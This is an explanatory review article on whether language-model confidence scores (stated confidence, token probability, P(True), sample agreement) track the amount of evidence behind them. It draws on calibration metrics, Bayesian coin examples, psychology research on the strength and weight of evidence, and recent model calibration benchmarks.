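# Do language model confidence reports track how much evidence the models have?

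## What would it mean for a confidence report to track evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When people use a model to answer questions, it may have only what it learned in training to go on, or the user may also supply a document, such as a contract or a page of search results. Either way, it helps to know how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers have several ways to get a confidence score from a model, such as asking it how sure it is or computing a score from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Depending on the score, software can then show the answer, withhold it or send the question to a stronger model.

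A confidence score that tracks evidence should usually be higher when the model answers from a whole document than when it answers from a scrap of it. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) describes a small test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was asked "What does AFC stand for?" repeatedly, with and without a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, the American football championship. With the paragraph, the model answered "American Football Conference" every time, which is right. Without it, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation" (apart from one slip in the wording), which is wrong for this question. Van Buuren's confidence score, the share of answers that coincide, was 1.0 in both conditions, so it did not reflect the difference in evidence.

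The abbreviation has both meanings, so the second answer is understandable, but the score doesn't reflect the ambiguity. Steady confidence can also be correct. When asked which team represented the AFC at that game, the model answered "Denver Broncos" with or without the paragraph, because it could answer from memory. Of 400 questions, van Buuren counted 54 like the Broncos question and 41 like the AFC abbreviation question. In another 175, the answers scattered once the paragraph was removed, as they should. On average, agreement fell as text was removed, but much more slowly than accuracy.

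The answer alone is even less useful for detecting lost evidence. *SELD* (2026), a study of what goes missing when software shortens a model's input, compared deleting a key sentence with deleting a control sentence of equal length. In 63 to 78% of the pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. When the answer stays the same, the confidence score is the only part of the output that could show a user that the model has lost evidence.

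### Four measures of confidence

*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced it as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, and much of the literature now calls it "verbalized confidence". Getting it takes only a prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and used a script to extract the number. Other researchers use a separate step, where they show the model the question again with its own answer and have it rate that answer from 0 to 100.

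*Token probability* comes from inside the model. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ after an input $x$, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

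This score is the probability of a particular wording, which is an imperfect measure of confidence in the claim itself. As Lin and colleagues point out, when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability even if the model consistently makes the same claim. The score also depends on the text just before the answer. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only this preceding text, from a bare question to the prompt that had produced the answers, the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, even though the evidence had not changed.

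Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got round the paraphrase problem with *P(True)*. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the proposed answer is true or false, and read the probability of the label for "True". Later work often rescales this so that the two labels sum to one:

$$c_{\text{P(True)}} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

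P(True) still comes from the logits, but it is the probability the model assigns to the answer being true, so the number of other ways to phrase the answer doesn't affect it.

*Agreement across samples* is the score in the AFC case. A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. One asks $m$ times, groups the answers that mean the same, and takes the share belonging to the most common group (or to the group of whichever answer one wants to score):

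$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \max_k \frac{m_k}{m}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$. This works on any model one can query. It does rest on an assumption that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, spell out: that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty about the world. The spread comes partly from a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. An operator who turns the temperature down will generally see more agreement, and the model will have learned nothing.

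### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Researchers mostly judge these scores against accuracy. A score $c$ is *calibrated* if, among the answers that receive confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

So answers at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. With a finite set of $N$ answers one sorts them into bins by confidence and computes the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

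$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the fraction of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. Ten bins are common. Kim and Kang use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

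Calibration concerns averages. Whether the score picks out the wrong answers is a separate matter, and the usual measure of it is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

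A perfect confidence score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5. Values in between can be less helpful than they sound. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about average for the literature it reviews. With that score, a user who wants to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers has to discard 52% of the correct ones.

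### Strength and weight

None of these formulas mentions evidence. To bring it in, it helps to have a case where the right answer is computable. Take a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, and an observer who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

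$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to separate a prediction from the amount of evidence behind it, which a single probability doesn't show. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 2/4, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty predicts it with probability 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. But the next few tosses can change the first observer's prediction much more than the second's.

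| | 1 head in 2 tosses | 20 heads in 40 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next toss is heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, after one more head | 0.60 | 0.512 |
| The same, after 16 more tosses with 12 heads | 0.70 | 0.569 |
| Probability that the coin's true rate of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The *strength* of evidence is how one-sided or striking it looks, and both records have the same strength, an even split. The *weight* of evidence is how much of it there is and how reliable it is, and here the records differ by a factor of twenty. (The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that human confidence follows strength more than weight.)

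The last row of the table matters for interpreting experiments because whether a confidence number should respond to the amount of evidence depends on which proposition the number is about. A model can correctly report 50% for the next toss after both records, but it makes a mistake if it is equally sure after both that the coin is roughly fair.

More evidence also doesn't always call for a higher number. Three heads in three tosses give a prediction of 0.80. If the record then grows to twenty heads in forty, the prediction falls to 0.50, even though the observer knows far more than before. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but in either case there is "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called that basis weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight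 of Arguments* gives the everyday example of a forecast of a calm day, which makes wind tomorrow less probable but adds to the weight of any conclusion about it.

If weight includes reliability, it seems that relevant evidence can reduce weight, although Keynes held that it always adds weight. Suppose the observer learns that somebody made up the results of thirty of the forty tosses. This information is relevant, but it leaves the observer with less evidence to rely on. A confidence report that tracks evidence must also be able to fall when some of the evidence turns out to be unreliable.

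### Three things "tracking" can mean

On the most demanding reading, a report tracks evidence if the probability it gives matches the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule yields for the evidence shown. After thirty heads in forty tosses, the report should be 31/42, or 0.738. For most real questions nobody can compute the posterior, so researchers check the direction of change instead. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) state this requirement for a hypothesis $H$, evidence $E$ and background knowledge $\theta$. Evidence that confirms $H$ should make $P(H \mid E, \theta)$ higher than $P(H \mid \theta)$, evidence against $H$ should make it lower, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Stronger confirmation should also produce a higher probability than weaker confirmation.

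The conditions hold $H$ fixed, but a model normally reports confidence in the answer it has just given, and that answer can change. A model might put 80% on "Asian Football Confederation", read the paragraph, and then put 80% on "American Football Conference". The reported number is the same, but the probability of each answer has changed a lot. So an unchanged number is weak evidence of a failure when the answer has changed. In the AFC case, the evidence against the model is the complete agreement it showed before it had the paragraph, on a question its input left open.

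On a more modest reading, the report only has to indicate whether the evidence is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer to it follows from the information in the context. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

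A context that is sufficient in this sense can still lead to a wrong answer, because it may contain a false statement. Models can also answer correctly without sufficient context. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 did so in 35 to 62% of such cases, and memory is one obvious source of those answers. A model could reasonably say "the document doesn't settle this, but I'm 90% sure". A single confidence number can't represent both whether the document settles the question and how likely the answer is to be right, so experimenters who collect only one number have to decide which of the two it should measure.

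Tracking can also be a matter of what happens next. After $m$ further tosses with $j$ heads, the coin prediction becomes

$$\frac{k+j+1}{n+m+2}$$

so the old evidence stands against the new in the proportion $n$ to $m$. A belief that rests on forty tosses should give way slowly, and one that rests on two should give way fast. A model could report a perfect 0.5 after each record in the table and then jump to 0.60 on the next head in both cases. It would match the exact posterior at the first reading and have lost the weight entirely. No single report can reveal this. One has to supply new evidence and watch, and Li and colleagues do so to express a belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

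A confidence report can give the right probability without showing whether the evidence is sufficient or how easily new evidence should change the belief, and different users need different parts of this information. Someone about to act on an answer mainly needs the probability to be right. Someone deciding whether to fetch another document needs to know whether the current one is enough. For an assistant that works from its own notes over many weeks, resistance to new evidence may matter most, because a belief held too weakly or too firmly will either flip at the first contrary remark or never change.

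### Why good calibration does not establish tracking

Since calibration is the standard test, it is tempting to treat a well-calibrated model as one that weighs its evidence. A made-up case shows the gap. Let half of a set of questions come with full evidence, and let the model get 90% of those right. The other half come with no evidence, and the model gets 50% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 70%. Now let the model report 70% confidence every time, whatever is in front of it. All the answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so

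$$\text{ECE} = |0.70 - 0.70| = 0$$

This model's report is 20 points too low when it has the evidence and 20 points too high when it doesn't, and the two errors cancel. Matta and colleagues prove that a constant report equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error on any set of questions. They add that calibration is a property of a score together with a set of questions. If the share of questions with evidence drops from half to a tenth, say because a search tool has broken, accuracy falls to 54% and the constant report is 16 points too high. A model that reported 90% with evidence and 50% without would remain calibrated.

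AUROC does distinguish the two models. The constant report scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and the 90-and-50 model scores about 0.74. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also distinguishes them. Lower is better, and the constant report scores 0.21 while the 90-and-50 model scores 0.17. Near-constant reports also occur in practice. On 1,500 short factual questions, Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen reasoning model's stated confidence and P(True) clustered near certainty whether the answer was right or wrong, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60. Agreement across samples had an AUROC of 0.83 on the same questions.

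But a good AUROC doesn't prove tracking either. A model can get one by recognising which questions are hard while ignoring the documents. Or suppose the 90-and-50 model reports 90% whenever a long passage accompanies the question and 50% whenever none does. On the original questions, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.74, just as if it had read every passage carefully. But if an experimenter replaced the passages with unrelated text of the same length, the model would still report 90% while getting half the answers wrong. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed, change the evidence, and check whether the confidence changes when the evidence warrants it and not otherwise.

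## What does psychology say about confidence and the amount of evidence?

Philosophers asked how confidence should depend on the amount of evidence long before psychologists measured how it does in people. The correct answer depends on what the person judging is uncertain about, which complicates the psychological experiments.

### Weight as the stability of a probability

In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce concluded that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. In his example, someone takes a bean at random from a large bag and hides it, and a judge guesses its colour by drawing other beans from the bag and putting each one back. Peirce rejected the rule of counting each bean as an equal argument for its colour and subtracting the white total from the black, because a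 lead of twenty black beans would then justify the same belief however many beans the judge had drawn. Twenty black and no white suggests a bag of mostly black beans, while 1,010 black and 990 white suggests an even mixture. If every mixture seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.95 that the hidden bean is black in the first case and 0.505 in the second.

Keynes's "weight" is close to Peirce's second number, although Keynes admitted at the start of his chapter on it that he was unsure how important it was. Peden (2018) points out that "weight of evidence" can also mean how far the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers use it for the balance of evidence about guilt.

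The philosopher Karl Popper used the distinction to object to treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Suppose a woman knows nothing about a coin and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2. She then reads a report of a million tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, and her probability is still 1/2. By the usual definition, the report was irrelevant because it didn't change her probability. Yet she now knows the coin's bias almost exactly, so a single probability can't express the weight of her evidence.

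Bayesians can accept this about a single probability but deny it about the woman's beliefs as a whole, because weight affects some other probabilities. For the coin with a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and twenty in forty give the same probability of heads on the next toss. But the probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 0.300 after the short record and 0.256 after the long one, because after the short record a first head makes a second noticeably more likely.

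James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, developed this reply in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). In his account, a probability's value reflects the balance of the evidence. The weight of the evidence is reflected in how tightly belief is concentrated on a few hypotheses about the objective chance, and so in how stable the probability tends to be when new data come in. Others represent a belief by a set of probabilities, so a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 can stand for thin evidence and 0.48 to 0.52 for plentiful evidence. Peden uses such imprecise probabilities to measure weight, and applies this measure to Popper's problem.

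An experimenter can detect neglect of weight from a single number only if the correct answer to the question changes with the amount of evidence, which isn't true of the question about the next toss.

### Griffin and Tversky's spinning coin

Griffin and Tversky used such a question in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), sent to the US Air Force office that funded the work, includes an earlier draft that describes the experiment in full. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin on its edge. Small imperfections make a spun coin favour one side. The students knew that this coin landed on its favoured side three times in five, but they didn't know which side that was. Each student saw twelve samples of between 3 and 33 spins, all with more heads than tails, and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads.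 The student whose answers came closest to the correct values won $20.

Bayes' rule makes the correct values easy to compute. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $1.5^{\,h-t}$. Taking logarithms, and writing $n = h + t$ for the number of spins, gives

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = n \times \frac{h-t}{n} \times \log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

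Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the coin favours heads, $T$ the hypothesis that it favours tails, and $D$ the sample. The first term is the weight of the evidence and the second is its strength. The two should count equally, because they are multiplied together and doubling either one doubles the log odds.

A sample of three heads and no tails has a weight of 3 and a strength of 1. A sample of ten heads and seven tails has a weight of 17 and a strength of 3/17. Weight times strength is 3 for both samples, so both give odds of $1.5^3$, or 3.375 to 1, that the coin favours heads, which is a probability of 0.77.

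Peirce rejected this subtraction rule for his beans, but it is correct here because only two coins are possible and both have a known bias. The problem rules out a coin that nearly always lands heads, so three heads in a row can't be evidence for one.

The students' median answers, in percent, were as follows.

| Lead of heads over tails | Exact posterior | Median answers, from the smallest sample to the largest |
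|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 (2–1), 60 (3–2), 55 (5–4), 54.5 (9–8) |
| 3 | 77 | 85 (3–0), 80 (4–1), 66.9 (6–3), 59.5 (10–7) |
| 5 | 88 | 92.5 (5–0), 77 (7–2), 64.5 (11–6), 60 (19–14) |

The answers in each row should be the same, but they fall as the sample grows. The medians for the equivalent samples 3–0 and 10–7 differ by more than 25 points. The students were also slightly less confident after 19–14 than after 2–1, though 19–14 is much better evidence.

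To compare the influence of strength and weight (the sample size), Griffin and Tversky converted the answers to log odds, took logarithms again, and regressed the results on the logarithms of strength and weight. Bayes' rule implies equal coefficients. In the draft they are 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for weight. If the number of spins doubles and the proportion of heads stays the same, the log odds should double, but with a coefficient of 0.17 they grow by only about an eighth.

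The students may have been roughly reporting the percentage of heads in each sample. In nine of the twelve samples, the median answer is within three points of that percentage. After 10–7, for instance, 58.8% of the spins are heads and the median answer is 59.5%. Griffin and Tversky cite earlier work in which people substituted the sample proportion for the posterior probability. Some students may have been answering a different question, about how often the coin lands heads, or they may have treated the coin like Peirce's bag, with any bias possible. For such a coin, 3–0 would be better evidence than 10–7 that it favours heads. A misunderstanding of this kind would be easier to correct than a general insensitivity to sample size. With only sixteen students, the exact coefficients matter less than the pattern.

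### Explaining overconfidence and underconfidence together

In the table, the students were overconfident about four samples, all with three or five spins, and underconfident about seven samples, all with nine or more spins. Griffin and Tversky used this pattern to reconcile two older findings.

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revise their beliefs too little, an error he called conservatism. In his best-known example, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and a second bag is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips with replacement, eight red and four blue. People typically put the probability that it is the mostly red bag between 0.7 and 0.8, when the correct answer is 0.97. But in 1971 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found nearly the opposite in researchers, who were far too sure that results from small samples would replicate.

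Both findings follow if people attend mainly to strength. Edwards's participants saw fairly large samples of moderate strength, which would make such people underconfident. The researchers were judging fairly strong effects in small samples, which would make them overconfident. Tversky (1992) compared strength to the warmth of a letter of recommendation and weight to the credibility of its writer in *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report on the same grant.

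The draft extends the idea to questions without a computable answer. In one study, 111 students predicted the outcomes of twelve events in the next two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. Their average confidence was 77%, and they were right 62% of the time. Another sixty students predicted their own answers to an opinion poll they would take months later. They were slightly underconfident, with 81% confidence and 87% accuracy. Griffin and Tversky argued that people form strong impressions of future events from little evidence, but have a lot of evidence about their own opinions.

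They tested this by having students interview a stranger for five minutes and then predict both their own and the stranger's moves in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Students were about equally confident in predicting their own moves (84%) and the stranger's (83%), but their accuracy was 81% for their own moves and 68% for the stranger's. This fits the theory, since the students knew far more about themselves. But nobody can count the observations behind self-knowledge, so "weight" is only an analogy here. People can also make a prediction about their own move come true by sticking to it, which they can't do for a stranger.

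A cleaner test of whether people notice the quality of evidence kept the sample fixed and changed the alternatives. Fifty students judged which of two types of foreign coin had produced a sample of seven heads in twelve spins. The first type landed heads 60% of the time. When the second type landed heads 50% of the time, the posterior probability of the first type was 54%. When the second type landed heads only 25% of the time, it was 95%. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%, a rise of 10 points when the correct rise was 41. The students seem to have judged how well the sample fitted the 60% coin and given little weight to how badly it fitted the other one.

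### When the reliability of each signal varies

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a similar neglect in people watching for change. In each of eighteen trials, a computer drew ten balls, starting from a mostly red urn. Before any draw, it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each draw, forty participants judged how likely it was that the switch had happened. The urns were split 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The screen displayed these settings throughout.

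The participants had all the information they needed to compute the right answer, and the researchers paid them by accuracy, but they still responded mainly to the colours of the balls and too little to the settings. Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. In a 60:40 urn pair, one ball should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. In a 75:25 pair the factor is 3, and in a 90:10 pair it is 9. The fitted model implies that participants used factors of about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.5, so they distinguished good evidence from poor evidence, but much less than they should have. Similarly, they acted as if a 2% chance of switching were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%.

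Random error could produce some of this. If the right answer is close to 1, almost any mistake is an underestimate. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second study with sequences whose exact posterior was the same under different settings, and concluded that error could not explain the pattern. Practice helped a little, mostly in the first few trials. In a follow-up, *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that people improved significantly in some of twelve environments and hardly at all in others, depending on how consistent the feedback was.

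Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, reduced the problem to a single signal. A participant starts with even odds between two possibilities and receives one signal that is correct with known probability $p$. The right posterior is then simply $p$. Across sixteen values of $p$ and 500 participants, answers were too high when $p$ was below 0.6, about right between 0.6 and 0.67, and too low above that. If $S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log odds that a signal deserves, the fitted curve for the log odds people give it is

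$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

The curve crosses the correct values at $p = 0.64$. A signal that is right 51% of the time moves people from 50% to about 52%, twice as far as it should, while one that is right 90% of the time moves them only to about 83%.

Earlier researchers had mostly missed the first half of this pattern. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin called underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". But as Augenblick and colleagues point out, none of the 21 relevant papers in that survey used a signal with $p$ below 0.6. They explain their curve by proposing that people have only a rough sense of how informative a signal is, so they treat every signal as closer to average than it is. Consistent with this, participants whose perceptions varied more made larger errors in both directions.

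The pattern may extend beyond the laboratory. In over five million sports-betting transactions, and in options on the S&P 500, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. Augenblick and colleagues use time to the outcome as a proxy for signal strength, since today's news is usually weak evidence about an index level months away. This proxy is indirect, and market prices also reflect attitudes to risk.

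A "strong signal" in this work is an informative one, whereas Griffin and Tversky count informativeness as part of weight. The single-signal curve can't explain their main result, because it gives the same value for 3–0 and 10–7: 0.79 when applied to the coin spin by spin, and 0.74 when applied to each sample as a whole. Explaining the gap between the two samples requires a separate tendency to underreact to the number of signals, which Augenblick and colleagues found in an additional treatment. So people seem to underreact both to differences in how informative each observation is and to the number of observations.

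### Evidence that builds up during a decision

Psychologists who study perception usually model a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Someone watching a flickering display, for example, collects evidence moment by moment and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. The drift rate, which is the average speed at which the total moves, represents the quality of the evidence, and the height of the threshold represents how much evidence the observer requires.

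*Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of such models, explains why confidence can't be based on the total or the drift rate alone. The total is always at the threshold when the observer chooses, so confidence based only on the total would be the same for every choice. An observer who could read the drift rate directly would not need to collect evidence over time. One proposal is that confidence grows with the product of the two, much as the log odds for the spinning coin depend on strength times sample size.

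Another is the balance of evidence, the difference between the totals for the two options at the moment of choice. Vickers, in *Where Does the Balance of Evidence Lie with Respect to Confidence?*, reviewed about half a dozen studies and found that this hypothesis explained confidence best. If people kept such a balance for the spinning coin, they would be equally confident after 3–0 and 10–7, as Bayes' rule requires. The Stanford students weren't equally confident, but they read a written summary rather than watching the spins accumulate, so the two results may reflect different ways of taking in evidence.

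In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac (2014) separately varied the strength of evidence (the proportion favoring one option) and its weight (the amount) in two perceptual tasks. Judging by response times, people relied about equally on strength and weight when choosing, but they relied too much on strength when stating their confidence. The evidence they required before stopping also changed with both, whereas in most models this threshold is fixed before the trial begins. The contrast between choice and confidence is less certain than the effect on confidence, because their 2016 journal article describes the results for choice differently. If this contrast holds, the amount of evidence can guide a person's choices and still be largely missing from their stated confidence.

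### Confidence that grows with the amount of material

All the neglect described so far makes confidence respond too little to the amount of evidence. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp reported what looks like the reverse in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, a real man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five answer options. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

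The judges' accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the later instalments contained little evidence they could use. The instalments did add biographical detail, which can make the picture of the man more vivid and coherent. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, the extra pages may have increased the apparent strength of the evidence without adding much to its weight. That would reconcile the findings, but Oskamp's experiment didn't measure the judges' impressions separately, so it can't rule out that they responded simply to the amount of text.

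Irrelevant information can also lower confidence. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues (1981), people became less confident that a man was a child abuser after learning that he managed a hardware store. In another, by Michael Troutman and James Shanteau (1977), participants judged whether a box held mostly white or mostly red beads. Both kinds of box also held fifty blue beads. Drawing two blue beads made participants less confident that the box was mostly white, although blue was equally likely from either kind.

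Griffin and Tversky offered one explanation for both the drops and the rises in confidence. They proposed that people judge how well a new item fits the hypothesis they have in mind and neglect how well it fits the alternative. Managing a hardware store doesn't fit the image of a child abuser, so that detail lowers confidence that someone is one. But almost any sensible answer to an interviewer's question about how to liven up a party fits "extrovert", so the answer raises confidence that the person is one, even though an introvert could have given the same answer.

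### Predictions for any judge

The accounts predict similar effects for some changes in the evidence and opposite effects for others. The table applies them to a problem with two known possibilities, like the spinning coin. The "volume" row describes a judge who responds to the sheer amount of material, which is one reading of Oskamp's result.

| Account | More observations, same proportion | More observations, same lead | More informative observations | Added material with no bearing on the question |
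|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Rises | No change | Rises | No change |
| Conservatism (Edwards) | Rises too little | No change | Rises too little | No change |
| Strength over weight (Griffin and Tversky) | Rises far too little | Falls | Rises too little | Rises or falls with apparent fit |
| Imprecise perception (Augenblick and colleagues) | Rises too little | No clear prediction | Rises too little, from too high to too low | Little or no change |
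| Balance of evidence (Vickers) | Rises | No change | Rises | No change |
| Volume | Rises | Rises | No clear prediction | Rises |

Massey and Wu's system-neglect hypothesis predicts that a judge will be too confident when the evidence is poor and not confident enough when it is good, as does imprecise perception of how informative the evidence is.

The first column is a poor test because confidence rises under every account, and only the size of the rise differs. An experimenter learns more by keeping the lead fixed while the sample grows, for example from 3–0 to 10–7. Under Bayes' rule, confidence should then stay level, but it will fall in a judge who follows strength and rise in one who follows volume. Adding irrelevant material also separates volume from Bayes' rule, although confidence could rise because the material happens to resemble the favoured answer.

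The fixed-lead test is valid only if the judge knows which biases the coin could have. If any bias is possible, confidence that the coin favours heads should be lower after 10 heads and 7 tails than after 3 heads and no tails. An experimenter who didn't state the possible biases could mistake this sound drop in confidence for neglect of weight.

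## How well calibrated are models when they answer from memory?

Most calibration studies give a model a question without supporting text, so its only evidence is what it learned in training. Researchers can measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but they rarely know how much of the training text bears on a given question. Few have studied whether confidence rises with the amount of relevant training text.

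### Token probabilities before and after post-training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "yes" follows a certain question a fraction $q$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $p$. The expected penalty is

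$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$, so pretraining pushes token probabilities towards calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large pretrained models were indeed well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that larger models did better.

The training target is a proportion, though, so the best probability for "yes" is 0.7 whether "yes" follows the question seven times in ten or seven hundred times in a thousand. A model that gave 0.7 in both cases would be perfectly calibrated on such questions, but its probability would reflect only the strength of the evidence in its training text (the proportion of "yes" answers), not the weight (the number of answers).

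Developers then train the model further to make it useful, often with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and let $q$ now be the chance that "yes" is correct. The expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For any $q$ above one half, this is highest at $p = 1$. The best policy is always to give the likelier answer, whether it is right 55% or 99% of the time. The token probability is near 1 in both cases, so a user can't use it to tell them apart.

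The best-known example of post-training worsening calibration is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar distortion in a model trained on human preferences, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it, so in that case the probabilities were too extreme but still informative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises more recent work by Xie and colleagues (2026), who also attribute overconfidence to the reward. They found that models that learn by imitating example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while several common methods of optimising a reward produce overconfidence.

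This made stated confidence more attractive. Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues got usable numbers from post-trained chat models with only a prompt, and these were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the models' sampled answers. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high and that agreement across samples was a better guide. Kim and Kang cite a study by Ni and colleagues (2024) in which token probability did better than stated confidence on less common questions.

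*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) compared models' stated confidence with how often they repeated an answer when asked the same question 100 times, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. For the reasoning model o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, but stated confidence still had "a lot of room to improve". On both measures, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini.

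### Recent models on easy and hard questions

In the best recent results, models' stated confidence is within a few points of their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private, four-option multiple-choice questions. Some needed spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, or for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer took the same test once, with internet access and a minute per question.

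| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank calibration by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a judge who guesses at random and always reports 25%. By ECE, GPT-5 Standard is marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and the volunteer is ahead of both. Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's latest releases, came last by a wide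 margin, with nearly all its reports either near 25% or above 80%.

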